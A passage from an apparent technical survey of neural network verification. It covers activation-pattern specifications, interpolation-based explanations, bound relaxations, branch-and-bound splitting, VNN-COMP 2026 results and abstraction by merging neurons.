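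Learned rules are weakest when there are many neurons and few examples. Gopinath and colleagues applied the tool to CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, to predict whether it would classify a picture of a car or truck correctly. They had 263,168 activation values for each of 497 images, so a tree could easily find pure paths by chance. The rule for correct classification had 66.99% precision on held-out images. But the published percentages imply that CLIP classified 100 of the 149 held-out images correctly, or 67.1%, so always guessing "correct" would have done as well. This result gives little support for Gopinath and colleagues' view that the rules show potential.

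### What the verifier proves about a rule

The proof attempt in step 6 covers only some of the inputs that satisfy σ. Prophecy takes the training inputs that satisfy σ and finds the smallest and largest value of each pixel and of each neuron at layer l. These ranges form one box of inputs and one box of activations. Marabou then searches for an input inside the first box, with activations inside the second, that scores higher for some other digit. Gopinath and colleagues call the boxes over-approximations, but the boxes are only guaranteed to contain the recorded inputs and their activations, and other inputs that satisfy σ may lie outside.

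A false rule can therefore pass the check. In the running example, suppose the only training inputs with h1 on are (0.9, 0.2) and (0.8, 0), both of class "different". The tree may then learn the false rule "if h1 is on, the class is 'different'". The boxes restrict x1 to [0.8, 0.9], x2 to [0, 0.2] and h1 to [0.7, 0.8], with h2 at 0. Every input within these limits has y of at least 0.7, so the rule passes the check. The counterexample (0.5, 0.4) lies outside the boxes, so the check does not cover it.

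If Marabou finds a violation or runs out of time for some of the other digits, Prophecy shrinks the region and tries those digits again. It first narrows the box of activations to the values produced by one training input, then, if needed, narrows the box of inputs to that same input. The last check only tests whether the network gives one known input its known class, so the procedure always succeeds. The strength of the proof therefore depends on the round in which each digit was settled.

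Marabou proved the rule for "5" in the first round, in 15 seconds. The rule's conditions apply to the ten-neuron layer, which appears to hold the final scores for the ten digits. The score for 5 must be above 2,202.6, and the score for every other digit except 9 must be below 1,800. These thresholds alone rule out eight of the nine other digits, so the rule nearly restates the class. The on/off rule for "2" is further from the output and was harder to prove, taking 20 minutes in total. In the first round, Marabou ruled out the digits 4 to 9 but timed out on 0, 1 and 3, and it remains unknown whether the network classifies any image in the original boxes as one of those three digits.

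### One pattern for a whole class

Prophecy finds many rules for each class. Geng, Le and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, looked for a single partial pattern, across all layers, that covers most of a class. They wanted an alternative to the usual specification, which is robustness within some distance of a reference image, measured as the largest change to any pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. The neighbourhoods that can be proved robust are too small to include new images. In one of their examples, a test image of a 1 is 0.53 away from the nearest training image, but changing that training image by 0.2 is enough to make the network output "8". A neighbourhood of the training image large enough to include the test image therefore can't be proved robust.

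Their mining method counts how often each neuron is on for training images of the class. If a neuron is on for at least a fraction δ of them, the pattern requires it to be on. If it is on for at most 1 − δ, the pattern requires it to be off. All other neurons stay free. Lowering δ puts conditions on more neurons, so the pattern covers fewer images. For the digit 1, which has 1,135 test images, the results were:

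| δ | Test images of 1 that follow the pattern | Other test images that follow it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1,124 | 8 |
| 0.99 | 959 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 456 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 126 | 0 |

At δ = 0.99, each condition holds for at least 99% of the training images of 1, but far fewer images satisfy all the conditions at once.

For a network with four layers of 256 neurons, Marabou proved that every input following the 0.99 pattern for 1 is classified as "1". The proof holds over the whole pixel space and needs no reference image. The pattern covers 84% of the test images of 1, while neighbourhoods of training images covered none. The 84% applies only to the digit 1, whose images resemble one another more than those of other digits do, although the paper's abstract gives it as a figure for MNIST. The 1.00 pattern covers 99% of the test images of 1, but it isn't a valid specification, because Marabou found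 inputs within 0.2 of a single image that follow the pattern and that the network classifies as 0, 2, 8 or 9.

This kind of proof shows that every input with the same activation pattern gets the same class. It adds nothing about the class of a single new image, because running the network to find the image's pattern also produces its output. The proof also doesn't show that the class is correct. *Understanding Neural Networks Properties by Testing and Specification Mining* (Xu, 2024) shows MNIST test images that the network misclassifies and that follow the pattern of the wrong digit.

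Geng and colleagues also combined patterns with neighbourhoods, so that the proof had to cover only inputs that were near a reference image and followed the pattern. From a verification competition, they took seven MNIST images with known adversarial examples (slightly altered copies that the network misclassifies). With the 0.99 patterns, they proved the property for all seven images at a distance of 0.05 and for six at 0.3. On CIFAR10, a collection of small colour photographs, they succeeded for three of seven images at 0.12, ten times the usual distance. For these images they used δ = 0.9 and checked only one wrong class per image.

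These larger distances don't mean that the network is robust to larger changes, because the proof covers only inputs that follow the activation pattern. The neighbourhood still contains adversarial examples that don't follow it, and an attacker who can alter the pixels has no reason to keep to the pattern.

In the 2023 paper, Geng and colleagues also checked whether one input can follow the patterns of two different digits. They could construct such an input for every pair of digits with δ = 1.00, and proved that none exists with δ = 0.99. This second result is weaker than a proof that every input following a digit's pattern is classified as that digit. Such a proof would imply that no input follows two patterns, but inputs can still be misclassified when the patterns don't overlap.

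### Removing conditions that the proof does not need

The mined patterns contain many conditions that a proof may not need. Dropping a condition enlarges the region, so if the proof still succeeds, it covers more images. Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, call a verified pattern minimal if dropping any condition makes the proof fail. A class may have several minimal patterns of different sizes, so a minimal pattern needn't be the smallest.

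Their most thorough method, Coarsen, goes through the conditions one at a time. It drops a condition, calls the verifier, and restores the condition if the proof fails. One pass is enough. If a property fails with a condition missing, it also fails after further conditions are dropped, because the region only grows and still contains the counterexample. A faster method, StochCoarsen, drops random groups of conditions together. The third, OptAdvPrune, generates adversarial examples and keeps the conditions that they violate, since those are the ones that might be keeping the examples out. It calls the verifier only at the end. For the digit 0, on the same kind of network as before, the three methods gave these results:

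| Method | Neurons with a condition | Verifier calls | Test images of 0 covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mined pattern, δ = 0.99 | 751 | 1 | 71.51% |
| Coarsen | 480 | 751 | 98.78% |
| StochCoarsen | 532 | 33 | 93.01% |
| OptAdvPrune | 618 | 15 | 81.32% |

More than a third of the mined conditions were unnecessary for the proof, and dropping them raised coverage to nearly all test images. The results for 1 and 4 were similar. Some of the remaining 480 conditions may also be unnecessary, because the method kept a condition whenever the verifier failed to finish within five minutes.

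Geng and colleagues also estimate that the regions grew in volume by a factor of up to a billion. To measure a region, they start from a central training image, change one pixel at a time until the input leaves the region, and multiply the resulting lengths. The estimate therefore compares the volumes of two boxes, parts of which may lie outside the regions. With 784 pixels, a billionfold increase in volume requires the range of each pixel to grow by only about 2.7% on average.

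In a two-dimensional slice of the inputs to ACAS Xu, a family of collision-avoidance networks for drones, neighbourhoods of three reference points covered 4.23% of the area where the correct advice is "weak left". The activation pattern shared by the three points covered 10.61%. A pattern mined from the whole area covered 26.36%, and removing unnecessary conditions raised this to 32.43%, which still left about two thirds of the area without a guarantee.

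For VGG-19, a much larger image classifier, the 2024 paper reports patterns over 8,192 neurons, which no verifier could handle. The researchers instead generated 100 adversarial examples for each selected image and found that none followed the pattern of the original class. But the attacks only tried to change the class, and the test would have been harder if they had also tried to preserve the pattern.

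Each of these patterns refers to particular neurons in one trained network, so retraining the network makes the pattern useless. *Specification Generation for Neural Networks in Systems* (2024) proposes deriving specifications from reference algorithms, which are existing programs for the same task. These specifications can apply to other networks, and experts can check them against what they know about the task.

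*NEUROLOGIC* (Geng, Xing and colleagues, 2025) gives up proof to handle more kinds of networks. The method finds the neurons in a layer that best separate one class from the rest, sets a threshold for each, and combines the resulting yes/no tests into a short logical rule. On four small benchmarks, the rules agreed with the network on 90% to 93% of inputs. The method also works on DistilBERT, a language model with six layers, where it links each test to words by masking them and checking whether the result changes. Although the rules begin with "for every x", they are supported only by their rate of agreement on sample data, so they are not guaranteed to hold for every input.

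### Explanations built around one input

The methods so far start from data about a class. In *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, Kolárik, Labbaf and colleagues (2026) start from a single input s and look for a condition that s satisfies and that guarantees the same class for every input that meets it. They use an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a formula combining logic and arithmetic has a solution.

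The solver receives two formulas. A states that the input equals s. B describes the network and states that the class is different from the one s gets. A and B can't both be true, and the solver's proof of this contains more information than the bare answer. A technique called Craig interpolation extracts from it a third formula, I, with these properties:

- A implies I, so s satisfies I.
- I and B can't both be true, so every input that satisfies I gets the same class as s.
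- I uses only variables that occur in both A and B, which here are the input features.

I is therefore a sufficient condition for the class, stated entirely in terms of the input. Take s = (0.9, 0.2) in the running example. Within its activation pattern, y is x1 − x2, so B requires x1 − x2 ≤ 0.5. A gives x1 ≥ 0.9 and x2 ≤ 0.2, so x1 − x2 ≥ 0.7, which is one valid interpolant. The negation of B's requirement, x1 − x2 > 0.5, is another, and it covers more inputs. Interpolation algorithms differ in which of these they return. Neither condition limits x1 and x2 separately, so both cover inputs such as (0.7, 0) that "x1 ≥ 0.9 and x2 ≤ 0.2" would exclude.

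Each ReLU in B gives the solver two cases to consider, and deep networks have too many combinations to check. Kolárik and colleagues reduce the work by using the neurons' states at s. They can guide a neuron, so the solver tries its state at s first but may still try the other. This changes only the search order, so it doesn't affect whether the explanation is correct. They can also fix a neuron in its state at s, which removes the other case from B.

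Fixing neurons changes the network that the solver analyses, so the resulting condition may be wrong for the original network. To correct this, the explanation must also require every fixed neuron to be in its fixed state. The two networks compute the same output for inputs that meet this requirement, so the guarantee also holds for the original. The input s satisfies the whole explanation, so at least one input does.

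Kolárik and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has three inputs between 0 and 4 and two hidden neurons:

a1 = ReLU(2·x1 + x3)
a2 = ReLU(−x1 + x2 − x3)

The class is 1 if a1 − 4·a2 is at least zero, and 2 otherwise. At s = (1, 1, 3), a1 is on and a2 is off. If both are fixed in those states, the expression becomes 2·x1 + x3, which is never negative, so the simplified network gives every input class 1. But the original network gives (0, 4, 0) class 2. Requiring a2 to be off, which means x2 ≤ x1 + x3, excludes that input and makes the explanation correct. The explanation is then narrower than necessary, because it doesn't cover (2, 2.5, 0), which turns a2 on and still gets class 1.

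To limit this loss, a hybrid method finds an adversarial example close to s and fixes only the neurons that have the same state at both points. It leaves the others free because they are the most likely to matter near the boundary between classes.

The experiments used 100 inputs from each of three image and two medical-record datasets, and networks with up to 14 hidden layers of 50 neurons. The direct method, with no guiding or fixing, never finished within the limits of 5 to 15 minutes per explanation on networks with more than four layers. Guiding alone sped up the solver by orders of magnitude, but the exact speedup on deeper networks is unknown because the direct method timed out on them. Fixing every neuron was fastest on the medical data and on traffic signs, but timed out on deeper networks for MNIST and CIFAR10, where the solver's arithmetic routine performed poorly. The hybrid method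 was usually the fastest or second fastest.

On networks that predict the risk of a heart attack, Kolárik and colleagues found that fixing neurons usually produced broader explanations, although it might be expected to produce narrower ones. They compared explanations of the same input, using an interpolation algorithm that stays fairly close to s. In 100% of cases, the explanation with every neuron fixed covered everything that the guided one covered. They suggest that the pattern's region is still large and that the simpler formula is easier to generalise from. With algorithms that return broader conditions, often neither explanation contained the other.

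When every neuron is fixed, the network is affine inside the region, so the broadest explanation there can be written down directly, without interpolation. It consists of the region's inequalities plus one for each other class, requiring that class's score to be lower than the predicted class's. Interpolation is more useful when some neurons stay free, because the explanation can then extend across several regions.

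The explanations are too large for a person to read. They can take up hundreds of megabytes, compared with a few kilobytes for those of VeriX, an earlier tool that explains a decision by finding input features that suffice for it. Kolárik and colleagues therefore use a program to extract particular facts from the formula, such as how far the pixels of a digit can darken before the guarantee no longer holds. The extraction takes a few seconds.

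## Ranges of activation values in place of exact values

An activation pattern specifies which neurons are on but not their exact values. Most verifiers instead compute a range for every value in the network and leave a neuron's on/off state unspecified unless its range determines it.

### Pushing a box of inputs through the network

The simplest ranges are intervals. Suppose a neuron computes z = a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ + b, and each xᵢ lies between lᵢ and uᵢ. The largest possible z takes uᵢ wherever the weight aᵢ is positive and lᵢ wherever it is negative. The smallest possible z does the reverse:

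max z = (sum of aᵢuᵢ over positive aᵢ) + (sum of aᵢlᵢ over negative aᵢ) + b
min z = (sum of aᵢlᵢ over positive aᵢ) + (sum of aᵢuᵢ over negative aᵢ) + b

The ReLU is a non-decreasing function, so it maps the interval [l, u] to [max(0, l), max(0, u)]. A verifier applies these two rules layer by layer, which takes roughly as much computation as running the network twice.

Verification researchers also use the ranges to classify neurons as stable or unstable. A neuron is stable if l is at least zero, so it passes its value through on the whole input region, or if u is at most zero, so it always outputs zero. A neuron with l < 0 < u is unstable, and only unstable neurons make the network nonlinear on the region. Azuma, Kim and Yamashita (2026), in *Order-2 Tightness of Block-Sparse SOS Relaxations for One-Layer ReLU Network Verification*, use interval bounds in this way to remove the stable neurons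 before the harder analysis.

In the running example, with both inputs between 0 and 1, each pre-activation lies in [−1, 1], so both neurons are unstable. The intervals for h1 and h2 allow h1 = h2 = 1, which no input can produce, so the resulting range for y is [0, 2], which is too wide to show that y never exceeds 1.

Splitting the input region into smaller boxes can fix this. Halving the range of each input gives four boxes. Where x1 is at least 0.5 and x2 is at most 0.5, the pre-activation of h2 is never positive, so y = h1, which is at most 1. The same holds in the opposite box, with h1 and h2 swapped. In the two boxes along the diagonal, each activation is at most 0.5, so the sum is again at most 1. Four boxes are enough here, but halving the range of each of the 784 pixels in an MNIST image would produce 2⁷⁸⁴ boxes.

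### Keeping relations between neurons

A zonotope describes each value as a centre plus multiples of shared noise terms, each of which ranges over [−1, 1]. In the running example, x1 = 0.5 + 0.5e₁ and x2 = 0.5 + 0.5e₂. The pre-activations are then

z1 = 0.5e₁ − 0.5e₂
z2 = −0.5e₁ + 0.5e₂

Because both use the same noise terms, the description still contains the fact that z2 = −z1. Affine layers cause no loss at all. At an unstable ReLU, the usual method encloses the function between two parallel lines with slope λ = u/(u − l):

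λz ≤ h ≤ λ(z − l)

It then writes h as the line midway between them plus a new noise term that covers the gap. Here λ is 1/2, so h1 = z1/2 + 1/4 + e₃/4 and h2 = z2/2 + 1/4 + e₄/4. When the last layer adds h1 and h2, the z1 and z2 terms cancel, leaving y = 1/2 + e₃/4 + e₄/4, which lies in [0, 1]. The zonotope proves the property without splitting the region, which intervals could not do.

The parallel lines allow some impossible values, including negative activations. The tightest description of one unstable ReLU by linear inequalities is a triangle with half the area:

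h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

This is the standard linear relaxation, and it has a useful connection to on/off states. Xu, Zhang and Du (2026), in *SART*, give the usual exact encoding, which adds a switch q that must be 0 or 1:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ z + M(1 − q), h ≤ Mq

M is a number at least as large as |l| and u. With q = 1 the constraints force h = z, and with q = 0 they force h = 0. The relaxation amounts to letting q take any value between 0 and 1, so that a neuron can be partly on. In the running example M is 1, and averaging the last two constraints gives h ≤ (z + 1)/2, which is the sloping top of the triangle.

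Many fast verifiers keep just one line above each unstable ReLU and one below. The upper line is the top of the triangle, and the lower line is αz for some α between 0 and 1. To bound an output, the verifier works backwards, replacing each activation by one of its lines until only the inputs remain. In the example, y ≤ (z1 + 1)/2 + (z2 + 1)/2 = 1, so this method also proves the property. α-CROWN, one widely used version, adjusts the slopes by gradient ascent to tighten the final bound.

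A rule that needs less computation sets α to 1 when u exceeds |l| and to 0 otherwise. Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* that with such adaptive rules, a tighter range for a neuron can produce a looser bound later. For example, suppose the output is h − 0.9z and z lies in [−1, 1.1]. The rule picks h ≥ z, so the output is at least 0.1z, and hence at least −0.1. If a better analysis narrows the range of z to [−1, 0.9], the rule switches to h ≥ 0, and the lower bound drops to −0.81, which is still sound but looser.

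### Precision, cost and what each description loses

| Description | What it records | Main loss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | lowest and highest value of each neuron | all relations between neurons | about two runs of the network |
| Zonotopes | linear relations, through shared noise terms | part of the relation between z and h at each unstable ReLU | grows with the number of noise terms |
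| Linear bounds | one upper and one lower line per neuron | relations that need several lines at once | a backward pass for each bound |
| Polyhedra with triangles | all three sides for every unstable ReLU | limits that only appear when neurons are considered jointly | a linear program for each bound |
| Multi-neuron relaxations | inequalities over groups of neurons | "either/or" facts | larger linear programs |
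| Exact on/off cases | everything | nothing | exponential in the worst case |

Shapes further down the table are generally more precise but take more computation. Every box is a zonotope and every zonotope is a polyhedron, but an analysis that uses a more general shape does not always compute tighter bounds. In the example, the zonotope gives h1 the range [−0.5, 1], which is wider than the interval [0, 1], although it gives a tighter range for y. A verifier can compute both ranges and keep the tighter one. The tool NNV, which uses a form of polyhedron called a star set, moves down the table as needed, from a loose relaxation to a tighter one and then, where feasible, to the exact analysis.

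Relations between values matter most for proving properties. Suppose two class scores are s1 = h + 0.1 and s2 = h, with h in [0, 1]. The first score is always higher, but the intervals [0.1, 1.1] and [0, 1] overlap, so the intervals alone don't establish this. Xu and colleagues describe the common remedy, which is to add a layer that computes the difference between the scores. The difference simplifies to 0.1, so intervals are then enough to show that it is positive. When the shared dependence lies further back in the network, adding this layer isn't enough, and the description has to preserve the relation through the earlier layers, as it also must when comparing two runs.

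All the relaxations in the table also lose "either/or" facts, because the sets they describe are convex. If a convex set contains two points, it contains every point on the line between them. The running example produces (h1, h2) = (1, 0) and (0, 1), so any convex description of the whole region must include (0.5, 0.5), where both neurons are on. Tightening the ranges therefore cannot prove "at most one neuron is on" for the full square.

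Semidefinite relaxations, which handle the exact condition h(h − z) = 0 through quadratic inequalities, are also convex, but they can still give exact bounds on particular outputs. Azuma and colleagues prove this for some networks with one hidden layer in which each unstable neuron shares inputs with at most one other. One of their conditions is that each neuron in a pair has inputs of its own that can switch it on or off whatever the shared inputs are. The running example doesn't meet this condition because its neurons share both inputs.

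### Splitting on neurons

A verifier can recover an "either/or" fact by treating the two cases separately. In the running example, suppose it goes back to intervals and splits on h1. If h1 is off, then y = h2, which lies in [0, 1]. If h1 is on, then z1 is at least 0. Since z2 = −z1, h2 must be off, so y = h1, which also lies in [0, 1]. Combining the two cases gives the true range of y, [0, 1].

The second case works only if the verifier uses the relation z2 = −z1. Plain intervals still put z2 in [−1, 1] and y in [0, 2]. Splitting on h2 as well wouldn't help, because intervals can't rule out "both on" away from the diagonal. *Closing the Loop* (2026) makes the general point that a pass which bounds each neuron independently can't exploit a neuron split. β-CROWN instead attaches a multiplier β ≥ 0 to each split. On the branch where z1 ≥ 0, adding βz1 to an upper bound keeps it valid, so z2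 ≤ −z1 + βz1. Choosing β = 1 gives z2 ≤ 0, and the verifier can mark h2 as off.

Verifiers combine ranges with splits in a search called branch and bound:

1. Compute bounds for the current subproblem. If they rule out a violation, close it.
2. Otherwise, look for an input that violates the property when run through the original network. If there is one, stop.
3. Otherwise, choose an unstable neuron and create two subproblems, one with the neuron on and one with it off.
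4. Continue until no subproblem is open. The property then holds.

Linear bounds already solve the running example, so a slightly larger network shows the search better. This network has three inputs between 0 and 1 and outputs |x1 − x2| + |x1 − x3| + |x2 − x3|. It combines three copies of the example, with six hidden neurons in total. It corresponds to the triangle graph from the hardness proof, and its true maximum output is 2. The linear relaxation allows all three terms to equal 1 at once, so it gives an upper bound of 3.

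Suppose the verifier first splits on whether x1 exceeds x2, which doesn't improve the bound in either half. In the half where x1 ≥ x2, it next compares x1 with x3. If x3 ≥ x1, the order is x3 ≥ x1 ≥ x2, so the on/off state of all six neurons is fixed. The output is then 2(x3 − x2), which is at most 2, and the subproblem closes. If x1 ≥ x3, the order of x2 and x3 is still unknown and the bound remains 3, so the verifier needs one more split, after which both cases close. The other half has the same structure. The whole proof takes five splits and six closed subproblems, compared with 64 conceivable on/off patterns.

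Once every neuron is fixed, each remaining subproblem is linear, as in the proofs by activation pattern, so a verifier that solves these subproblems exactly is complete. The ranges are meant to close most branches long before then. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) describes how verifiers tighten the bounds again after each split to slow the growth of the tree, and notes that splitting has also worked for activation functions that aren't piecewise linear.

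When a network has few inputs, splitting the input region may work better than splitting on single neurons, as in the four-box proof above. To compare two runs, *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* splits on whether a neuron's value rises or falls from one run to the other.

### How much the choice of split matters

A poor early choice of which neuron to split can force a verifier to repeat the same work in both halves of the search tree. Standard heuristics score each unstable neuron with little computation. Polarity gives higher scores to neurons whose range is balanced around zero, BaBSR estimates how much a split would tighten the bounds, and Pseudo-Impact tracks how much past splits on a neuron helped.

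In *Learning to Split*, Swisa and Katz (2025) trained a reinforcement-learning agent to choose splits inside the verifier Marabou. They tested it on ACAS Xu, a family of small collision-avoidance networks. Training used about 5% of the queries and took two hours, and each test query had a one-hour limit.

| Heuristic | Safety queries solved (of 170) | Average time | Robustness queries solved (of 2,970) | Average time |
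|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned agent | 147 | 693 s | 2,848 | 328 s |
| Polarity | 143 | 771 s | 2,826 | 349 s |
| BaBSR | 145 | 776 s | 2,794 | 377 s |
| Pseudo-Impact | 107 | 1,347 s | 2,407 | 750 s |

The agent is about 10% faster than the best fixed heuristic on the first set and 6% faster on the second. The largest saving Swisa and Katz report, 56%, is relative to Pseudo-Impact. Their toy network for showing why order matters is less convincing. They say that splitting on its first neuron is better because, when that neuron is off, the second must be off too, whereas splitting on the second leaves the first undecided either way. But the same implication means that the first must be on whenever the second is on, so splitting on the second does decide the first in one of the two cases.

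Davis and colleagues instead spend more computation on the first few splits. For each candidate neuron, their method simulates two levels of splitting and scores the outcome. In Marabou, a split that settles *a* neurons in one branch and *b* in the other gets a score of *ab*/(*a* + *b* + 1), so settling five neurons in each branch scores higher (2.3) than settling nine in one and one in the other (0.8).

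The gains depended heavily on the verifier and the task. With lookahead, Marabou using BaBSR solved 47 of 235 queries about regions defined by activation patterns, up from 30. On handwritten digits the effect was small and sometimes negative. α,β-CROWN, a stronger verifier that runs on graphics processors, solved 619 of 1,072 queries with lookahead and 617 without it, but lookahead made the proofs that needed branching 15% to 24% faster.

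A verifier can also reuse what it learns about impossible combinations. In the three-input example, no input has x1 > x2, x2 > x3 and x3 > x1, so the corresponding three neurons can't all be on. In *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) record such combinations, along with those that can't contain a violation, and reuse them in later queries on the same network. This is sound when the later query covers a subset of the earlier inputs and forbidden outputs, since shrinking those sets can't make a ruled-out combination possible, but enlarging them can.

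In searches for the largest safe perturbation of an MNIST image, which involve many overlapping queries, reuse cut the average time from 316 to 234 seconds and raised the number of searches completed from 160 to 185 out of 1,000. On 491 queries about a spacecraft docking controller, where the verifier repeatedly halved the input region, the average time fell from 84 to 44 seconds.

A verifier can also use fewer switches. Xu and colleagues use the identity ReLU(z) = (z + |z|)/2 to show that some unstable neurons in the last hidden layer need no on/off variable. When a verifier minimises h1 + h2, for example, the minimisation pushes each activation down to max(0, z), so the constraints h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z are enough. Maximising the sum still requires the switches. Computing both bounds therefore takes about half the usual number of switches in that layer. Their verifier treats each hidden layer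 in turn as if it were the last, and uses the resulting ranges to fix the on/off state of neurons in later layers. They report that, in the best cases, its timeout rate was 53% lower than Marabou's and 40% lower than β-CROWN's.

### What verifiers can handle in 2026

The yearly competition VNN-COMP runs verifiers on shared benchmarks with fixed time limits. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best tools again combined linear bounds with branch and bound on graphics processors. α,β-CROWN won, solving 3,164 of the 3,373 queries in the main track, 1,982 by proof and 1,182 by counterexample. Vibecheck, which a two-person team wrote in two months with the AI coding agent Claude Code, came second with 3,108.

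These are the winner's results on a selection of the benchmarks:

| Networks | Parameters | Queries | Proved | Refuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, fully connected | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 |
| Power-grid models with sigmoid and trigonometric functions | 4,000–680,000 | 69 | 62 | 6 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 |
| Traffic-sign networks with binary weights | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 |
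| CIFAR-100 residual networks | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 |
| TinyImageNet residual network | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 |
| VGG-16, image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 |

Three tools solved every ACAS Xu query within a limit of about two minutes per query. Swisa and Katz used safety queries from the same family, and their best heuristic left 23 unsolved after an hour. Hardware accounts for part of the gap, since they ran Marabou on a single processor with 2 GB of memory, but better bounds probably matter more here than a better order of splits.

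The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. VGG-16 is by far the largest network in the table, but there are only 18 queries for it, and some of them let only a single pixel change. The number of unstable neurons matters more, and it depends on the input region as well as on the network. The ReluSplitter benchmark shows this with networks rewritten so that stable neurons become unstable while the function stays the same. For instance, a value z between 1 and 3 equals 2 + ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z), which replaces one stable neuron with two unstable ones. The rewritten network has the same true properties, but they are harder to prove.

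Some networks are still hard to verify at modest sizes. α,β-CROWN solved 38 of 60 robustness queries (63%) for convolutional image classifiers trained to be easy to certify. The organisers had chosen 18 of the 60 because the same verifier had failed on them with a limit of 1,000 seconds. It had timed out on 5% of the 60,000 queries from which they drew the set.

The vision transformers have only two or three layers and classify about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, and the queries let each pixel change by at most 1/255. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 queries, while the winner reported 123. The designers had removed images with known counterexamples, so a false claim of a proof would be hard to detect on this benchmark. ACT also gave ten penalised answers elsewhere. In the safeNLP language benchmark, the proofs cover a 4,000-parameter classifier that reads sentence embeddings,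 but not the language model that produces them.

The competition results also give a rough idea of how much splitting adds. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, searches for counterexamples and then tries linear bounds without any splits. It proved 544 properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 1,607 on the same benchmarks. On malware classifiers, SuperSimple proved 120 properties and α,β-CROWN proved 121, so splitting was almost unnecessary. On CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, SuperSimple proved none and α,β-CROWN proved 266, but the benchmark designers had already removed the queries that simple linear bounds could prove. The overall ratio therefore overstates the benefit of splitting on an ordinary collection of queries.

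Eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner gave one such answer, and NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94. Soundness is a mathematical property of an abstraction's rules, but a program can implement those rules incorrectly or lose the guarantee through rounding error.

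## Smaller networks built by merging neurons

A verifier that computes ranges still has to handle every neuron of the original network. The alternative is to build a smaller network and analyse that instead. Chau, Křetínský and Mohr point out in *Syntactic vs Semantic Linear Abstraction and Refinement of Neural Networks* (2023) that the usual ways of shrinking a network, such as deleting weights or training a small network to imitate a large one, create no formal link between the smaller network and the original. The methods below try to provide that link. Some let each weight be a set of values, and some add an interval to the next layer's biases. Others keep an ordinary small network and bound or estimate how far its outputs can be from the original's.

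### Weights that are sets

*Abstraction based Output Range Analysis for Neural Networks* (Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal, 2020) introduced interval neural networks, in which every weight and bias is a range. To run one on an input x, we pick a number from each range and compute as usual. The output set F(x) contains every result we could get this way.

They shrink a network by merging groups of neurons within each layer. If a group of n neurons feeds a group in the next layer with weights from w_min to w_max, the merged connection gets the weight range [n·w_min, n·w_max]. In their example, two neurons feed two others with weights 7, 10, 8 and 11, so the merged weight is [14, 22]. The factor n is necessary because the merged neuron replaces n neurons. If two neurons each output 1 and feed the next layer with weight 1, the next layer receives 2, and a single neuron that outputs 1 needs a weight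 of 2 to match this. The merged bias ranges from the smallest to the largest bias in the group, without the factor n.

Merging h1 and h2 in the running example gives one neuron h. The weights from x1 are 1 and −1, so the merged weight a lies in [−1, 1], and so does the weight b from x2:

h = ReLU(a·x1 + b·x2)
y = 2h

For the input (0.9, 0.2), choosing a = 0.5 and b = −0.5 gives h = 0.35 and y = 0.7, which is the true output. Other choices of a and b give outputs from 0 to 2.2. Over the whole unit square, the output set is [0, 4], twice as wide as the [0, 2] that interval arithmetic gives for the original network.

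The abstract neural networks of Sotoudeh and Thakur generalise this idea from intervals to other shapes. Their algorithm takes the weight matrices one at a time:

1. Replace each group of columns (the neurons that feed the layer) with a weighted average of those columns, and each group of rows (the neurons in the layer) with a weighted average of those rows. The averaging weights are non-negative and sum to 1.
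2. Multiply each merged column by the number of neurons in its group.
3. Consider every possible choice of averaging weights, and find the tightest shape that contains all the resulting matrices.

Step 3 involves infinitely many choices. Sotoudeh and Thakur prove that for convex shapes it is enough to consider the choices that put all the averaging weight on one neuron per group. This makes the list finite, but with ten groups of five neurons on each side of the matrix, it still has 5²⁰ entries, or about 95 trillion. Intervals don't require the list, because the smallest and largest weights in each block give the same answer. Considering only the listed choices is unsound for a description that isn't convex, such as a plain list of matrices. In the running example, the list would contain only (1, −1) and (−1, 1) as values of (a, b), and for the input (0.9, 0.2) these give y = 1.4 and y =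 0 but not 0.7.

The choice of shape makes a large difference in this example. Every average of (1, −1) and (−1, 1) has b = −a. Intervals can't express this constraint, but an octagon can because it limits the sums and differences of pairs of numbers. With an octagon, the output set runs from 0 to 2|x1 − x2|, which is [0, 1.4] for (0.9, 0.2) and [0, 2] over the square. This proves the class "same" whenever the inputs differ by at most 0.25, but it can never prove "different", because a = b = 0 is an allowed average and gives y = 0 for every input. No convex shape can exclude this average, so the mistake was merging two neurons with opposite weights.

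### Which activation functions allow it

To show that the merged network is sound, we have to find, for each input, weights that reproduce the original output exactly. In Sotoudeh and Thakur's proof, the merged neuron outputs the average of its group's activations. Let the group's activations be v1, …, vn, with average v̄, and let the group's weights to some neuron in the next layer be w1, …, wn.

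1. Some pre-activation between the smallest and the largest in the group must produce v̄. This is true for any continuous activation function.
2. Some allowed incoming weights must produce that pre-activation. A suitable average of the weights of two neurons, the ones with the smallest and largest pre-activations, does so.
3. The next layer must receive w1·v1 + … + wn·vn, so the merged neuron's outgoing weight has to be that sum divided by v̄. If no activation is negative, the result is n times a weighted average of w1, …, wn, so it lies within the allowed range. (If all the activations are zero, any weight will do.)

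The construction is therefore sound for any continuous activation function that never outputs a negative number, such as ReLU or the sigmoid. Leaky ReLU doesn't qualify, because it multiplies negative numbers by a small constant instead of replacing them with zero. Sotoudeh and Thakur show what goes wrong with this network, where σ is the activation function:

h1 = σ(x), h2 = σ(−x)
y1 = h1 + h2, y2 = h1, y3 = h2

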